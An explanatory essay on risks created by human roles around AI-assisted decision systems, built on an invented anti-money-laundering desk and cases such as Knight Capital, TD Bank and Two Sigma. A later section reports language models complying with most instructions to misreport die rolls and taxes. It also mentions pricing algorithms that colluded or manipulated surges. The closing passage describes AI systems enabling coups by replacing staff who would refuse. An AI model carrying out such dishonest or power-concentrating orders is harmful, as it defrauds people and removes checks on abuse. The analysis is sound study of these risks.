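# Risks created by human roles and positions within AI-assisted decision systems

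## The positions people hold around an AI system

An AI-assisted decision system consists of the software, people and procedures that together produce a decision, with an AI output informing, preparing or carrying it out. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan and which payments to stop, insurers use them to sort claims, and trading firms use them to place orders. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), an inquiry into AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), cites a survey in which 81% of financial firms were adopting AI at some level. Mills found that most retail firms still have someone who reads the output, signs it off, or watches a screen and can step in.

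Putting a person beside an AI system is a design choice that can create risk of its own, even though it is natural to think of that person as a safeguard. Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can decide how far an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of actions through software tools) works without its user, separately from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent may still have to ask before every step. The claim that this choice can create risk needs more argument. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) warn in *AI and Human Oversight* that merely inserting people into the decision cycle may open new responsibility gaps, meaning harms for which no person had enough control and knowledge to be fairly held responsible. Mills writes that human oversight is "not a simple safeguard", because reviewers may be overloaded, lack the right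 information or rely too readily on the model.

Adding a reviewer to an AI system can increase risk if other people in the organisation rely on the reviewer to catch mistakes. If the AI makes a hundred mistakes and the reviewer catches three, the ninety-seven that remain are an improvement as long as nothing else changes. But whoever tunes the system may tolerate more errors because somebody will read the output, and an executive may approve a use they would otherwise have refused. Whether the reviewer catches more errors than the others let through depends on the whole arrangement, so it can't be judged from the reviewer's work alone.

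### An invented monitoring desk

An example helps here. The bank below is invented, and so are all its numbers.

The bank runs an anti-money-laundering desk. Money laundering means passing criminal proceeds through accounts and businesses until they look legitimate, and banks must by law watch for it. Software scores each transaction by how much it resembles laundering. If the score is above a set threshold, the system raises an alert, and an analyst checks the transaction against the bank's file on the customer (the "know your customer" or KYC file). An alert on an innocent transaction is a false positive. If the analyst still finds the transaction suspicious, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to the authorities, which in the UK means the National Crime Agency.

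Every month the bank handles 1,000,000 transactions, and 500 of them are suspicious. At the present threshold the system flags 80% of the suspicious transactions and 1% of the rest:

- 0.80 × 500 = 400 alerts on suspicious transactions
- 0.01 × 999,500 = 9,995 false positives

That gives 10,395 alerts, of which 400, or 3.8%, are real. An analyst who opens an alert has about a one in 26 chance of finding a suspicious transaction. Someone who has heard only the 80% and 1% figures will probably expect better odds. Ordinary transactions outnumber suspicious ones by about two thousand to one, so even a small error rate on the ordinary ones produces far more false alerts than real ones.

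Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 100 suspicious transactions that the system now misses, but it would also flag many more innocent customers. Raising it would flag fewer innocent customers but miss more laundering. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better model or better data.

Without the analysts, the bank would have to report 9,995 innocent transactions along with the 400, or find another way to tell them apart. The risks of placing people carelessly are therefore not a reason to remove them.

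### Six positions around one payment

Suppose a small importer, a long-standing customer, sends £9,000 to a supplier it has never paid before. Several people have already influenced what happens next.

A vendor trained the scoring model and sells it to many banks. The bank's engineers, the builders, connected the model to the payment records and chose which data it receives. If they left out trade documents, the model cannot distinguish a new supplier from a shell company. A threshold setter in the risk department set the threshold at 70. The payment scores 71 and becomes an alert; at 69, nobody would have looked at it. A reviewer, the analyst, opens the alert and must close or escalate it. A supervisor runs the desk, decides how many analysts work there, and rechecks a sample of the alerts they close. An accountable executive, who has probably never heard of the importer, answers to the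 regulator for the bank's defences against money laundering.

One person may hold three of these positions in a small firm, while a committee may control the threshold in a large one. Four properties define a position more than its job title does: authority (what its holder may change or stop), information (what they can see when they act), time (how long they have before the outcome takes effect or the next case arrives), and answerability (what they must explain and can face consequences for). The positions on the invented desk are as follows.

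| Position | Authority | Information | Time | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Can change the model for all its clients | The model's design, little about this bank's customers | Weeks, between releases | Its contract with the bank |
| Builder | Chooses the data and the connections | Test results, few real cases | Weeks or months | Delivery of a working system |
| Threshold setter | Decides what becomes an alert | Monthly totals, no missed cases | Days or weeks | The size of the workload |
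| Reviewer | Closes or escalates one alert | One alert and one customer file | Minutes | Each alert they close |
| Supervisor | Sets staffing and sample checks | Closure counts and the sample | A day | The backlog and the quality of review |
| Accountable executive | Can fund, restrict or stop the system | A summary for the board | A month or a quarter | The whole area, to the regulator |

No position in the table has everything, and none could. An executive who had to read 10,395 alerts a month would have no time for other work. Delegation means that people answer for things they do not personally see. It becomes dangerous when they have no means of checking or changing those things, such as a test they can order, a figure that would reach them if the system went wrong, or a contract term that lets them refuse an update.

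The clearest example is an accountable executive whose firm buys a model from a vendor. Firms told Mills that they expect to remain responsible for outcomes, and many said they have limited visibility into, or control over, the models they buy. Mills also notes that some AI models update continuously, which strains governance that relies on a check before deployment. An executive may therefore be accountable for a model that no longer behaves as it did when they approved it.

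The threshold setter has the opposite problem, having much authority but little feedback. In the table, this person answers for the size of the workload because it appears in a monthly total. The 100 missed transactions are not counted there. They never appear on an analyst's screen, so no analyst can close them wrongly, and the bank may learn of one only if the police ask about it. A threshold setter under pressure to cut costs can raise the threshold and immediately improve every number they are judged by.

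A reviewer can fail for lack of time, and someone else decides how much time they get. At ten minutes each, 10,395 alerts a month take about 1,730 hours, which is the work of roughly a dozen analysts at 150 hours each. If the supervisor has only six analysts, each alert gets about five minutes. Their job description hasn't changed, and they may still escalate any alert. But five minutes may be too short to find out whether the importer's new supplier exists, and an analyst who can't find out will have to guess from the score.

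Mills asks firms for a similar inventory. He says a firm must be clear about what the person in the loop is expected to do, what information they receive, when they can intervene, how they record a challenge and how escalation works, because it won't be enough to say that a person remains in the loop.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The most common terms for people's positions around an AI system refer to a loop. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, from 2019, name three approaches. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and intervenes when needed. A human in command sets the system's goals, limits and degree of autonomy but does not review individual decisions.

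People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest, especially "in command". Kandikatla and Radeljić introduce it as ultimate authority over a system's objectives, but illustrate it with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's safety predictions in a clinical trial. By the definitions above, that researcher is in the loop. The difference matters because someone who sets limits needs to know how the system behaves over thousands of cases and can take weeks to decide, while someone who approves a single prediction needs information about one patient that day.

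Kandikatla and Radeljić tie the form of oversight to the level of risk. They want people in the loop where decisions carry high or medium risk, and on the loop where the risk is low or where monitoring and occasional intervention are enough and don't slow operations. Their example of on-the-loop work is financial fraud detection, which is close to what the invented desk does, but the desk doesn't fit a single form. An analyst must approve every suspicious activity report before it leaves the bank, so reports have a human in the loop. Nobody approves the 989,605 transactions that the system does not flag, and anyone who watches the totals for unusual changes is at best on the loop. The threshold setter is in command of much of the system, whether or not the bank uses that term. The bank can truthfully tell its regulator that a human reviews every alert, but alerts cover only about 1% of its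 transactions.

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), which is about the US Department of Defense, argues for dropping the image of the loop. It argues that the image was helpful for simpler, linear systems but has outlived its usefulness as systems have become more complex, and that it appeals partly because it is comforting to think that humans are accountable in the end. The case of the desk supports this worry about comfort. The loop terms still seem useful, though, because they mark real differences when whoever uses them says which decision they are talking about.

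### The five roles in the Mills Review

A finer scale avoids some of this trouble by starting from what the person does. Mills's July 2026 Review sets out five roles for the human, taken from Feng and colleagues. Such scales are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely controlling undersea machines.

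A human operator uses AI as a tool. A collaborator plans and acts together with the AI. A consultant receives options and a recommendation from the AI, then decides. An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared. An observer monitors outcomes while the AI acts continuously within agreed limits. Mills does not predict that every use of AI will progress through all five roles, and he distinguishes autonomy from automation. If a bank puts AI into a step that software already performed, such as an automatic loan assessment, nobody's role changes. On the invented desk, replacing a rule-based score with an AI score would not change the analysts' role, but it would change once the AI began to read the alerts.

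Mills gives examples from compliance work for each role. An operator asks the AI to summarise a customer's KYC file. A collaborator builds a money-laundering case with the AI, each testing the other's hypotheses. Up to this point, the analyst sees the material and does much of the thinking, and the four properties stay fairly close together.

The consultant is harder to define because the Review describes the role in two ways. In the summary, and in the tables that apply the scale to firms and to regulation, the AI recommends and the human decides. In the pages that introduce the scale, the AI leads and the human gives guidance. Law firms have repeated both versions. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) describes the human as giving guidance, while Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* describes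 the human as deciding. The original scale, by Feng and colleagues, is closer to guidance, because its consultant can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over the work or edit it freely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scale with one by Morris and colleagues, where the consultant is an AI that is involved only when a human calls on it.

When Mills applies the scale, he uses the sensible reading for a bank, in which the AI recommends and the human decides. But his own example for alerts shows how quickly humans can stop deciding individual cases. In it, the AI leads the sorting of alerts and proposes which ones to escalate, while humans "set risk appetite", meaning how much risk the bank will accept. A bank could put "consultant" on its organisation chart under either of two arrangements. If the analysts on the invented desk decide on every proposal,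 they still face 10,395 decisions a month. If they only set the risk appetite, they may face a handful, and the AI in effect closes most alerts by itself.

When the analyst acts as an approver, the AI investigates the suspicious activity and drafts the report, and the analyst approves the filing. The analyst now sees a finished argument for suspicion, written by the system they are supposed to check. Feng and colleagues say it is an open question how to prevent disengagement and meaningless approvals at this level. This concern overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. The agent also contacts their approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission, which means much depends on who wrote the conditions for asking.

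At the highest level of autonomy, the AI adapts its own detection strategies and pursues investigations, while humans monitor for drift, the gradual worsening of a model as the world around it changes. Mills expects few parts of finance to become entirely autonomous, and he thinks this level of autonomy strains the rules that hold named managers responsible. Feng and colleagues give their observer only activity logs and an emergency off switch. At the invented bank, an observer who sees the system closing the wrong alerts cannot correct any of them. If they switch the system off, a million transactions a month go through unmonitored unless the bank has kept another system, or enough analysts, in reserve.

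## How one person's mistake or good judgement spreads through a system

An analyst on the invented desk who wrongly closes the importer's alert lets through one payment of £9,000. A threshold setter who picks the wrong score lets through every payment like it until somebody moves the score back. The two positions differ in reach, meaning the number and size of the outcomes one position can change before someone else can step in. As a rough formula:

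reach = cases per month × stake in each case × months before anyone else can intervene

Reach is the set of cases a position could change, for better or worse. A careful threshold setter has as much reach as a careless one, but a mistake does harm only in the cases it gets wrong. Time, the easiest part of the formula to overlook, runs until someone with the authority to stop the problem notices it.

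Automation shifts influence from the people who handle cases to whoever sets the standard for judging them. Suppose twenty clerks at a bank picked out suspicious payments by eye. Each would apply their own standard, so a clerk who misjudged new suppliers would misjudge only about a twentieth of them. Scoring software replaces the twenty standards with one. Customers benefit from the consistency because their treatment no longer depends on which clerk opens the file. But whoever chooses the standard now decides for everybody, and the clerks who stay on as reviewers see only the payments the software flags.

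A threshold's errors are also more alike than an analyst's. If an analyst overlooks one suspicious payment in ten, and each lapse is independent of the others, a launderer who makes three payments has a one in a thousand chance of getting all three past the analyst. A threshold that misses one of the payments will probably miss the other two, because similar payments get similar scores.

### One setting against one careless reviewer

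Suppose the threshold setter on the invented desk raises the threshold to reduce false alerts. The false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, and detection falls from 80% to 60%. These figures are also invented.

| Per month | Present threshold | Raised threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious transactions flagged | 400 | 300 |
| Suspicious transactions missed | 100 | 200 |
| False positives | 9,995 | 4,998 |
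| Alerts in all | 10,395 | 5,298 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| Analyst hours, at ten minutes an alert | about 1,730 | about 880 |

The number of missed cases doubles, while every figure in the monthly report improves.

An analyst who reviews 500 of the current 10,395 alerts, a little over half a month's work, handles about 19 real ones. If the analyst becomes careless and misses a further tenth of those, the bank loses about two suspicious cases a month. The raised threshold loses 100, roughly 50 times as many. If every analyst on the desk became equally careless, the bank would lose 40. An analyst who closed all 500 alerts unread, whether from laziness or for a bribe, would lose 19.

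The factor of 50 depends on how far the threshold moves. A change that took detection from 80% to 78% would lose ten cases a month, about five times the careless analyst's two. The gap widens if the threshold takes longer to correct. If the supervisor's sample checks expose the analyst after a month, while the risk department reconsiders the threshold once a year, the analyst will have lost two cases and the larger threshold change will have lost 1,200.

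Raising the threshold may be a good decision, though. The desk has only six analysts, who have about five minutes for each alert at the present threshold and would have about ten at the raised one. Suppose they recognise 70% of the 400 real alerts when rushed, but 95% of the 300 that remain at the raised threshold. They would then find 285 instead of 280, and investigate about 5,000 fewer innocent transactions each month. But if they already recognise more than 75% when rushed, they would find fewer at the raised threshold however careful they were, because only 300 real alerts would be left to find. The right threshold therefore depends on how well the analysts work, which the threshold setter's monthly totals don't show.

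Good judgement needs the same route to spread. An analyst may work out from a customer's file that one kind of shell company keeps its payments just small enough to avoid an alert. The analyst, acting alone, can report that customer and perhaps a few others. If the threshold setter acts on the discovery, the change applies to a million transactions a month.

Three well-known failures show how this has happened in practice. They involved older automation, with fixed rules and conventional software, and none depended on machine learning or an AI agent. They are still relevant because someone has to configure an AI system too, and that person's settings also apply to every case at once. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) states that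 the risks of AI adoption are not all new, though AI could accentuate some of them.

### Knight Capital's missing server

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In the summer of 2012 it was preparing for the 1 August launch of a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. Knight had to install new code on the eight servers that ran its order router, the software that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the market. The fullest official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

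A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The new code also reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. When flagged orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg started up and, without the counter, kept sending orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced about 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

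Several people had a chance to step in before the losses grew. Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees were on the loop, watching a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but they had no quick way to intervene. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits, fell behind when trading was heavy, and had no link to the router that could have stopped the orders.

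The technology team could change the router, but Knight had given it no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The router kept trading while the team looked for the fault. In one attempt to limit the first mistake, the team made a second with very large reach by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

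One technician's slip could cost $460 million only because other people had earlier left dead code on live servers, reused its flag, and let the router trade without an automatic limit on the firm's total exposure. The SEC says that a simple double-check of the deployment could have averted the events. With an exposure limit, the same slip would probably have cost far less, since the router would have stopped even if no one yet understood the fault.

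Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system and added an item to a checklist, but nobody asked whether other systems could send erroneous orders. If one person had asked, their good judgement could have spread through the firm. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the market access rule, although the rule required certification that the controls themselves complied. The SEC (2013) brought its first case under that rule against Knight, which agreed to pay $12 million.

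Power Peg was ordinary code that an engineer could read line by line. The FSB warns that some kinds of AI are complex and hard to explain, which could increase the risks of relying on a model. A similar fault in a learned model could take longer to find, so it is more important that someone can stop the system before knowing what is wrong.

### TD Bank's paused rules

Enormous numbers of trades went wrong at Knight in less than an hour, while decisions about money-laundering controls at TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the US, stayed in force for years. The main official account is the *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that enforces the money-laundering rules. The bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements with the Justice Department but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's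 findings. According to one of those plea agreements, quoted in Bradley's *$3B TD Bank AML Settlement Is A Wake-Up Call For All Banks* (2024), the bank failed to substantively update its transaction monitoring from at least 2014 to 2022.

TD's monitoring software ran on "scenarios", rules that each raised an alert for one pattern, such as large cash deposits. A payment that no scenario covered could not trigger an alert, whatever its size. According to Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus* (2024), 92% of the bank's transaction volume went unmonitored from January 2018. When FinCEN announced the penalty, it said the bank had failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions.

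The gaps came from a few decisions, some of them small. In 2011 senior managers paused a scenario for large cash deposits in commercial accounts. They meant the pause to be temporary, but it lasted at least a decade. The paused scenario would have raised more than 150 alerts on one group of customers who claimed to trade in precious metals. In 2012 staff proposed a scenario for domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries payroll and bill payments. A senior manager rejected it, and the bank continued to monitor almost none of those transfers.

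Another decision at the bank resembles the invented threshold setter's. After internal auditors found in 2018 that some high-risk countries were not being monitored, managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of false positives. Staff could therefore take countries off the list when the risk had passed, but they could not add any. FinCEN also found that, early in the period, the bank tuned its scenarios largely by the share of alerts that became suspicious activity reports. On the invented desk, a similar measure would rise from 3.8% to 5.7% while the number of missed cases doubled.

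It is hard to say which person's decisions had the widest effect here. The vendor had supplied standard scenarios in 2008, and the bank used them without checking whether they suited its products. A technology head ran the system and reported to the global head of anti-money-laundering at the Canadian parent. The US officer whom the bank had made responsible for compliance lacked direct authority over the technology head, left the approval of scenario changes to a subordinate, and generally did not review the approvals. With responsibility divided this way, nobody had the job of ending the temporary pause, and such a pause can last a decade.

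Some employees noticed suspicious activity that the software did not flag. In 2021 an analyst investigated possible human trafficking after a colleague referred the activity by hand. Many of the accounts had moved money through Zelle, a service for payments between individuals, and no automated alert had flagged any of it. The analyst sent a senior manager examples of the "activity that we are missing". Staff had first asked for a Zelle scenario in October 2020, but the bank did not add one until February 2023. From 2017 to 2021 staff proposed six new scenarios, and the bank implemented none of them in that time.

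These analysts had the information needed to set the thresholds, but no authority to change them. Criminals may have acted on the gaps sooner than the bank did. According to FinCEN, the bank's own investigators were aware that "bad actors target TD", partly because its policies differed from those of other banks. If launderers seek out a gap, the harm it causes can grow for as long as it stays open, even if the setting never changes.

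The global head of anti-money-laundering, one of the people who could have intervened, learned in August 2023 that a replacement system would capture far more wire transfers than the existing one. Executives heard about the difference in at least four presentations over the following months. According to FinCEN, the bank began to reduce the risk only after one of its regulators learned of the gaps.

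TD estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff to handle the alerts from full monitoring. This is the invented desk's problem on a larger scale. When a bank decides how much its software should flag, it must also decide how many people will review the alerts. At TD, limited staffing had long kept the number of alerts down.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

A reviewer can also have a large effect if each case involves enough money. In February 2016 hackers broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and sent payment orders in its name to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held its dollar reserves. The orders travelled over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. The US Department of Justice puts the theft at $81 million. In a court complaint against a Philippine bank and others, Bangladesh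 Bank (2019) alleged that the thieves tried to steal nearly $1 billion, that $101 million left the account, and that a Sri Lankan bank returned $20 million of it.

Those official documents establish the sums, but the account of how people stopped the other payments comes from the press and is less certain. Fortune (2016) reported 35 orders, of which 30 never went through. The average order was therefore worth nearly $30 million, so one employee deciding whether to release an order had as much money at stake as an analyst who handles a couple of thousand payments like the importer's.

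The orders carried valid authentication, and New York Fed staff could not tell from the text that hackers controlled the terminals in Dhaka. Fortune (2016) reported that the staff's reviews focused on sanctions and money laundering, though the Fed often held orders back to fix typing and formatting errors.

According to unnamed sources in BusinessLIVE's *How New York Fed fumbled over the Bangladesh Bank cyber heist* (2016), the word "Jupiter" helped by raising concern at the Fed and leading to closer scrutiny. The word was in the address of the Philippine bank branch that was to receive hundreds of millions of dollars more. By coincidence, US sanctions against Iran covered a tanker and a shipping firm named Jupiter.

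Only employees of Bangladesh Bank could have known at once that the orders were false, but they had less chance to find out than their position suggests. American Banker's *New York Fed Had 'Major Lapse' in Theft, Bangladesh Says* reports that the hackers struck at the start of the Bangladeshi weekend, when few people were at work, and that a printer error further delayed discovery. A US criminal complaint quoted in PYMNTS's *Anatomy Of A Bank Heist, SWIFT-ly Done By Phishers* adds that malware interfered with the bank's usual confirmations and records of its messages. The New York Fed queried doubtful payment instructions, but hardly anyone was in the office to answer.

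The Fed executed some orders without waiting for answers. Inquirer's *New York Fed questioned after hack on Bangladesh account* reported that Carolyn Maloney, a member of the US Congress, asked why the Fed had sought reconfirmation of all 35 orders but executed the first five before receiving it. The Fed said it would try to address her questions. Transfers on its payment system are often instantaneous and final, so a person who queries a payment after its release has very little power to correct the mistake, and only somebody at another bank could then intervene.

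A bank employee with no responsibility for Bangladesh's reserves saved $20 million of them by querying a spelling mistake. Hackers stealing from the reserves had written "fandation" instead of "foundation" in the name of a Sri Lankan organisation, and the payment was returned. Fortune (2016) credits Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, with asking about the name, while American Banker credits the Sri Lankan bank that received it.

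If the sources behind the Jupiter story are right, the match that helped protect several hundred million dollars was a false positive, because the Philippine branch had nothing to do with the Iranian sanctions. Someone tuning the Fed's screening a year earlier could reasonably have set the software to ignore such a common word, which would have reduced false alerts.

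## How people in trusted positions can misuse AI systems

The technician at Knight Capital made an honest mistake, but someone in a position with large reach can also misuse it on purpose. Suppose the supervisor of the invented desk has a friend whose company launders money. Today the supervisor needs an analyst to close the alerts on that company, and the analyst may refuse or report the request. If the bank replaces the analysts with AI agents, the supervisor no longer has to persuade anyone. One new instruction to the agents could cover every future alert on the company. If an auditor asks, the supervisor can say that the instruction was only to spend less time on established customers, and that the agents chose which alerts to close.

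AI can let a supervisor do more alone, remove colleagues who might have refused to help, and give the supervisor software to blame. These effects can also occur separately. A researcher in a fully staffed firm may be able to change a model without anyone's help, and a manager whose staff are willing to help can still blame the software. AI also removes some opportunities for misuse. When it replaces an analyst, a money launderer can no longer bribe that analyst.

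### The trading models at Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, uses forecasts from computer models built by its researchers to decide which securities to buy and sell for clients. In September 2025, US authorities brought criminal and civil cases against Jian Wu, a former researcher at the firm. He was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, and the claims that they and the SEC make about his conduct are allegations.

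The SEC (2025), in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, alleges that Wu, a model developer at Two Sigma, secretly changed at least fourteen models that he had created or helped to create, between November 2021 and August 2023. He allegedly told the firm that the models made their own forecasts, when his changes had made them largely copy other Two Sigma models. According to the SEC, the firm then traded in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that it had not intended, which did at least $165 million of harm to certain clients. Two Sigma later repaid them.

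The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (2025), alleges that Wu acted to raise his own pay and that the firm gave him inflated year-end compensation of about $23 million. The alleged harm to clients was about seven times that amount, so a firm that judged the risk of his position by how much he could take for himself would have badly underestimated it.

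If the allegations are true, Wu did not have to place unusual orders himself, because the firm acted on his altered forecasts as it would on any others. A trader distorting the firm's positions by hand would have had to keep placing such orders for almost two years, and colleagues might have asked about them.

Two Sigma had an approval step, but according to the prosecutors, Wu covertly altered his models' parameters, the numbers that determine how a model turns data into a forecast, after the models were approved and released. He also allegedly tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform. On this account, the approvers relied on evidence from the person seeking approval. The firm had separated building a model from approving it, but the person who built a model could still alter it once it was in use. The prosecutors add that when the firm discovered the scheme,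 Wu made further changes to hide the earlier ones, which would mean that he still had the ability to alter the models. Neither the prosecutors nor the SEC call the models AI, but a firm could have the same weakness in its controls over any model that learns from data.

The criticism of Two Sigma doesn't depend on whether Wu is guilty. Earlier in 2025, the SEC said the firm had waited four years to address vulnerabilities that its own staff had raised, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). The staff had said that many employees had unrestricted access to a database of parameters for some of the trading models. Like the analysts at TD Bank, they could report the weakness but depended on others to fix it.

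Wu denies responsibility. In a December 2023 court filing quoted by ThinkAdvisor, he blamed the losses on "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions, and said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. If that is true, it is harder to argue that changing a model was in itself a breach of trust, but the allegations that he misled the firm about the forecasts and concealed what he had done would remain unanswered. The practice would also make the firm look worse, because an abusive change is hard to distinguish from a routine one when unapproved changes are common.

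### Cheating by instruction

Wu is accused of choosing the changes himself, so he could hardly say that a machine had chosen them. A person who gives an AI system only a goal might be able to say that. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can instruct a machine without explicitly telling it to cheat.

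In their first study, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people in the US to four groups. Each person watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which each group instructed in a different way.

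| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A program following rules | Wrote down which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of examples | about 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

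People who cheated by writing rules had to state that a one should become a six, while those with the dial could just turn it towards profit. Köbis and colleagues think this makes cheating morally easier, because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. That explanation fits the last two rows of the table better than the second. People who had to write explicit rules had little room to deny what they were asking for, and the researchers had not expected their honesty to fall. Perhaps handing over the reporting makes cheating easier even without an excuse.

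The dial may also exaggerate the effect. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who set it at random would have counted as a cheat six times out of seven. The main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead, but a random setting would usually raise those too. Changing the labels on the dial did not change the pattern. It seems safe to conclude that people with the dial cheated more, but the 15% figure is less certain.

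A second study, of 801 people, let those in the three machine groups choose between using the program and reporting for themselves. About half used the program whichever way they had to instruct it, although Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would do so when it offered a better excuse. Those who used it were honest at almost the same rates as in the first study. So people did not seem to seek out the excuse, though many took advantage of it once they had it. In a further experiment, people who chose an agent by its record of past reports preferred dishonest agents, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans. A manager who picks a system because of its results could likewise choose a dishonest one without giving a dishonest instruction.

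### Human and machine agents given dishonest orders

In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in plain language, one set for a human agent and one for an AI. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, which was close to the rate among the people who had written explicit rules. There was no clear sign that people asked the AI to cheat more often than they asked the human.

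The agents differed much more than the instructions did. Köbis and colleagues recruited another 975 people to act as agents, and gave the same instructions to them and to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The human agents earned a bonus for reporting what the instructor wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. Neither the people nor the models were told whether the instructor was writing for a human or a machine.

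The fourth study repeated the test with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, and a 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross. This time people did ask for slightly more cheating from machines than from humans. On average, they intended an AI to declare 83% of their income and a human agent to declare 85%.

Across the two tasks, human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. The models complied with about 95% of such instructions in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax game. In the die-roll task, the rate was 98% for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 79% for Llama 3.3. Only 55 instructions in the die-roll task and 76 in the tax game asked an AI to cheat fully, but these small numbers probably don't explain such a wide gap between people and models.

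The researchers also tried adding warnings against dishonesty. A general reminder about fairness had little effect on most of the models in the die-roll task. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's own instructions, worked best. But a user who wants to cheat will not add such a ban, so a firm would have to insert it automatically and know in advance which kind of cheating to forbid. Köbis and colleagues find the need for such a specific ban discouraging, because a general warning would be much easier to apply widely.

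### From die rolls to the workplace

Köbis and colleagues cite evidence that behaviour in the die-roll task predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices, and that behaviour in the tax game reflects how people pay real taxes. But those links mostly concern people who act for themselves, so we can't infer from them whether someone who turns a dial towards profit in an experiment would do the same with an AI system at work.

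The stakes were also small. Full cheating in the die-roll task gained a participant 25 cents, and nobody risked a job, a fine or a colleague's contempt. A larger reward might tempt more people, while the risk of dismissal might deter them, so it is hard to say whether the laboratory figures are too high or too low. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks left out social factors, such as the chance to collude. They also note that instructions to a machine may leave more evidence than instructions to a person. A system can store every prompt and setting, while a manager's spoken hint leaves no record.

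The rates for particular models will also become outdated, because developers have replaced the four models since the researchers compared them in January 2025. Newer models may refuse more often, though the oldest of the four, GPT-4, responded best to the warnings.

Köbis and colleagues mention real cases that resemble the experiments, including a rent-setting algorithm that engaged in unlawful price fixing and ride-hailing software that was meant to maximise profit and prompted drivers to move in order to create artificial price surges. These cases show that a profit goal can lead a system to misconduct, but not that the people who set the goal hoped it would.

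When a manager delegates work to an AI agent and misconduct follows, it can be difficult to establish whether the manager acted in bad faith. Suppose a lending manager's bonus depends on the number of loans. The manager could tell the clerks to overlook missing payslips, and the clerks would know what they were being asked to do. The manager could instead give an AI agent the goal of approving more loans, and never ask how it did so. That instruction might be innocent, because a human in command is supposed to set goals without reviewing each decision. A bank therefore can't treat a broad goal as a sign of bad faith. It would need to know whether the manager had reason to expect the misconduct, and whether they avoided finding out.

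The comparison between ways of instructing a machine seems more useful than any of the percentages, because a firm can decide how explicit its staff's instructions must be. People cheated more when they could instruct the machine without stating the dishonest part.

### The loss of subordinates who can refuse

A wrongdoer who needs other people's help may be refused, because those people have consciences or fear being caught. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, applies this point to whole states. Rulers need soldiers to use force, civil servants to govern and workers to keep the economy going. Even dictators depend on these people, and because any of them may withdraw their help, power is spread through society. If AI systems that obeyed one leader could do this work instead, they could carry out orders that human staff would have refused. Strikes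 and civil disobedience might also fail, because the leader could replace the strikers with AI.

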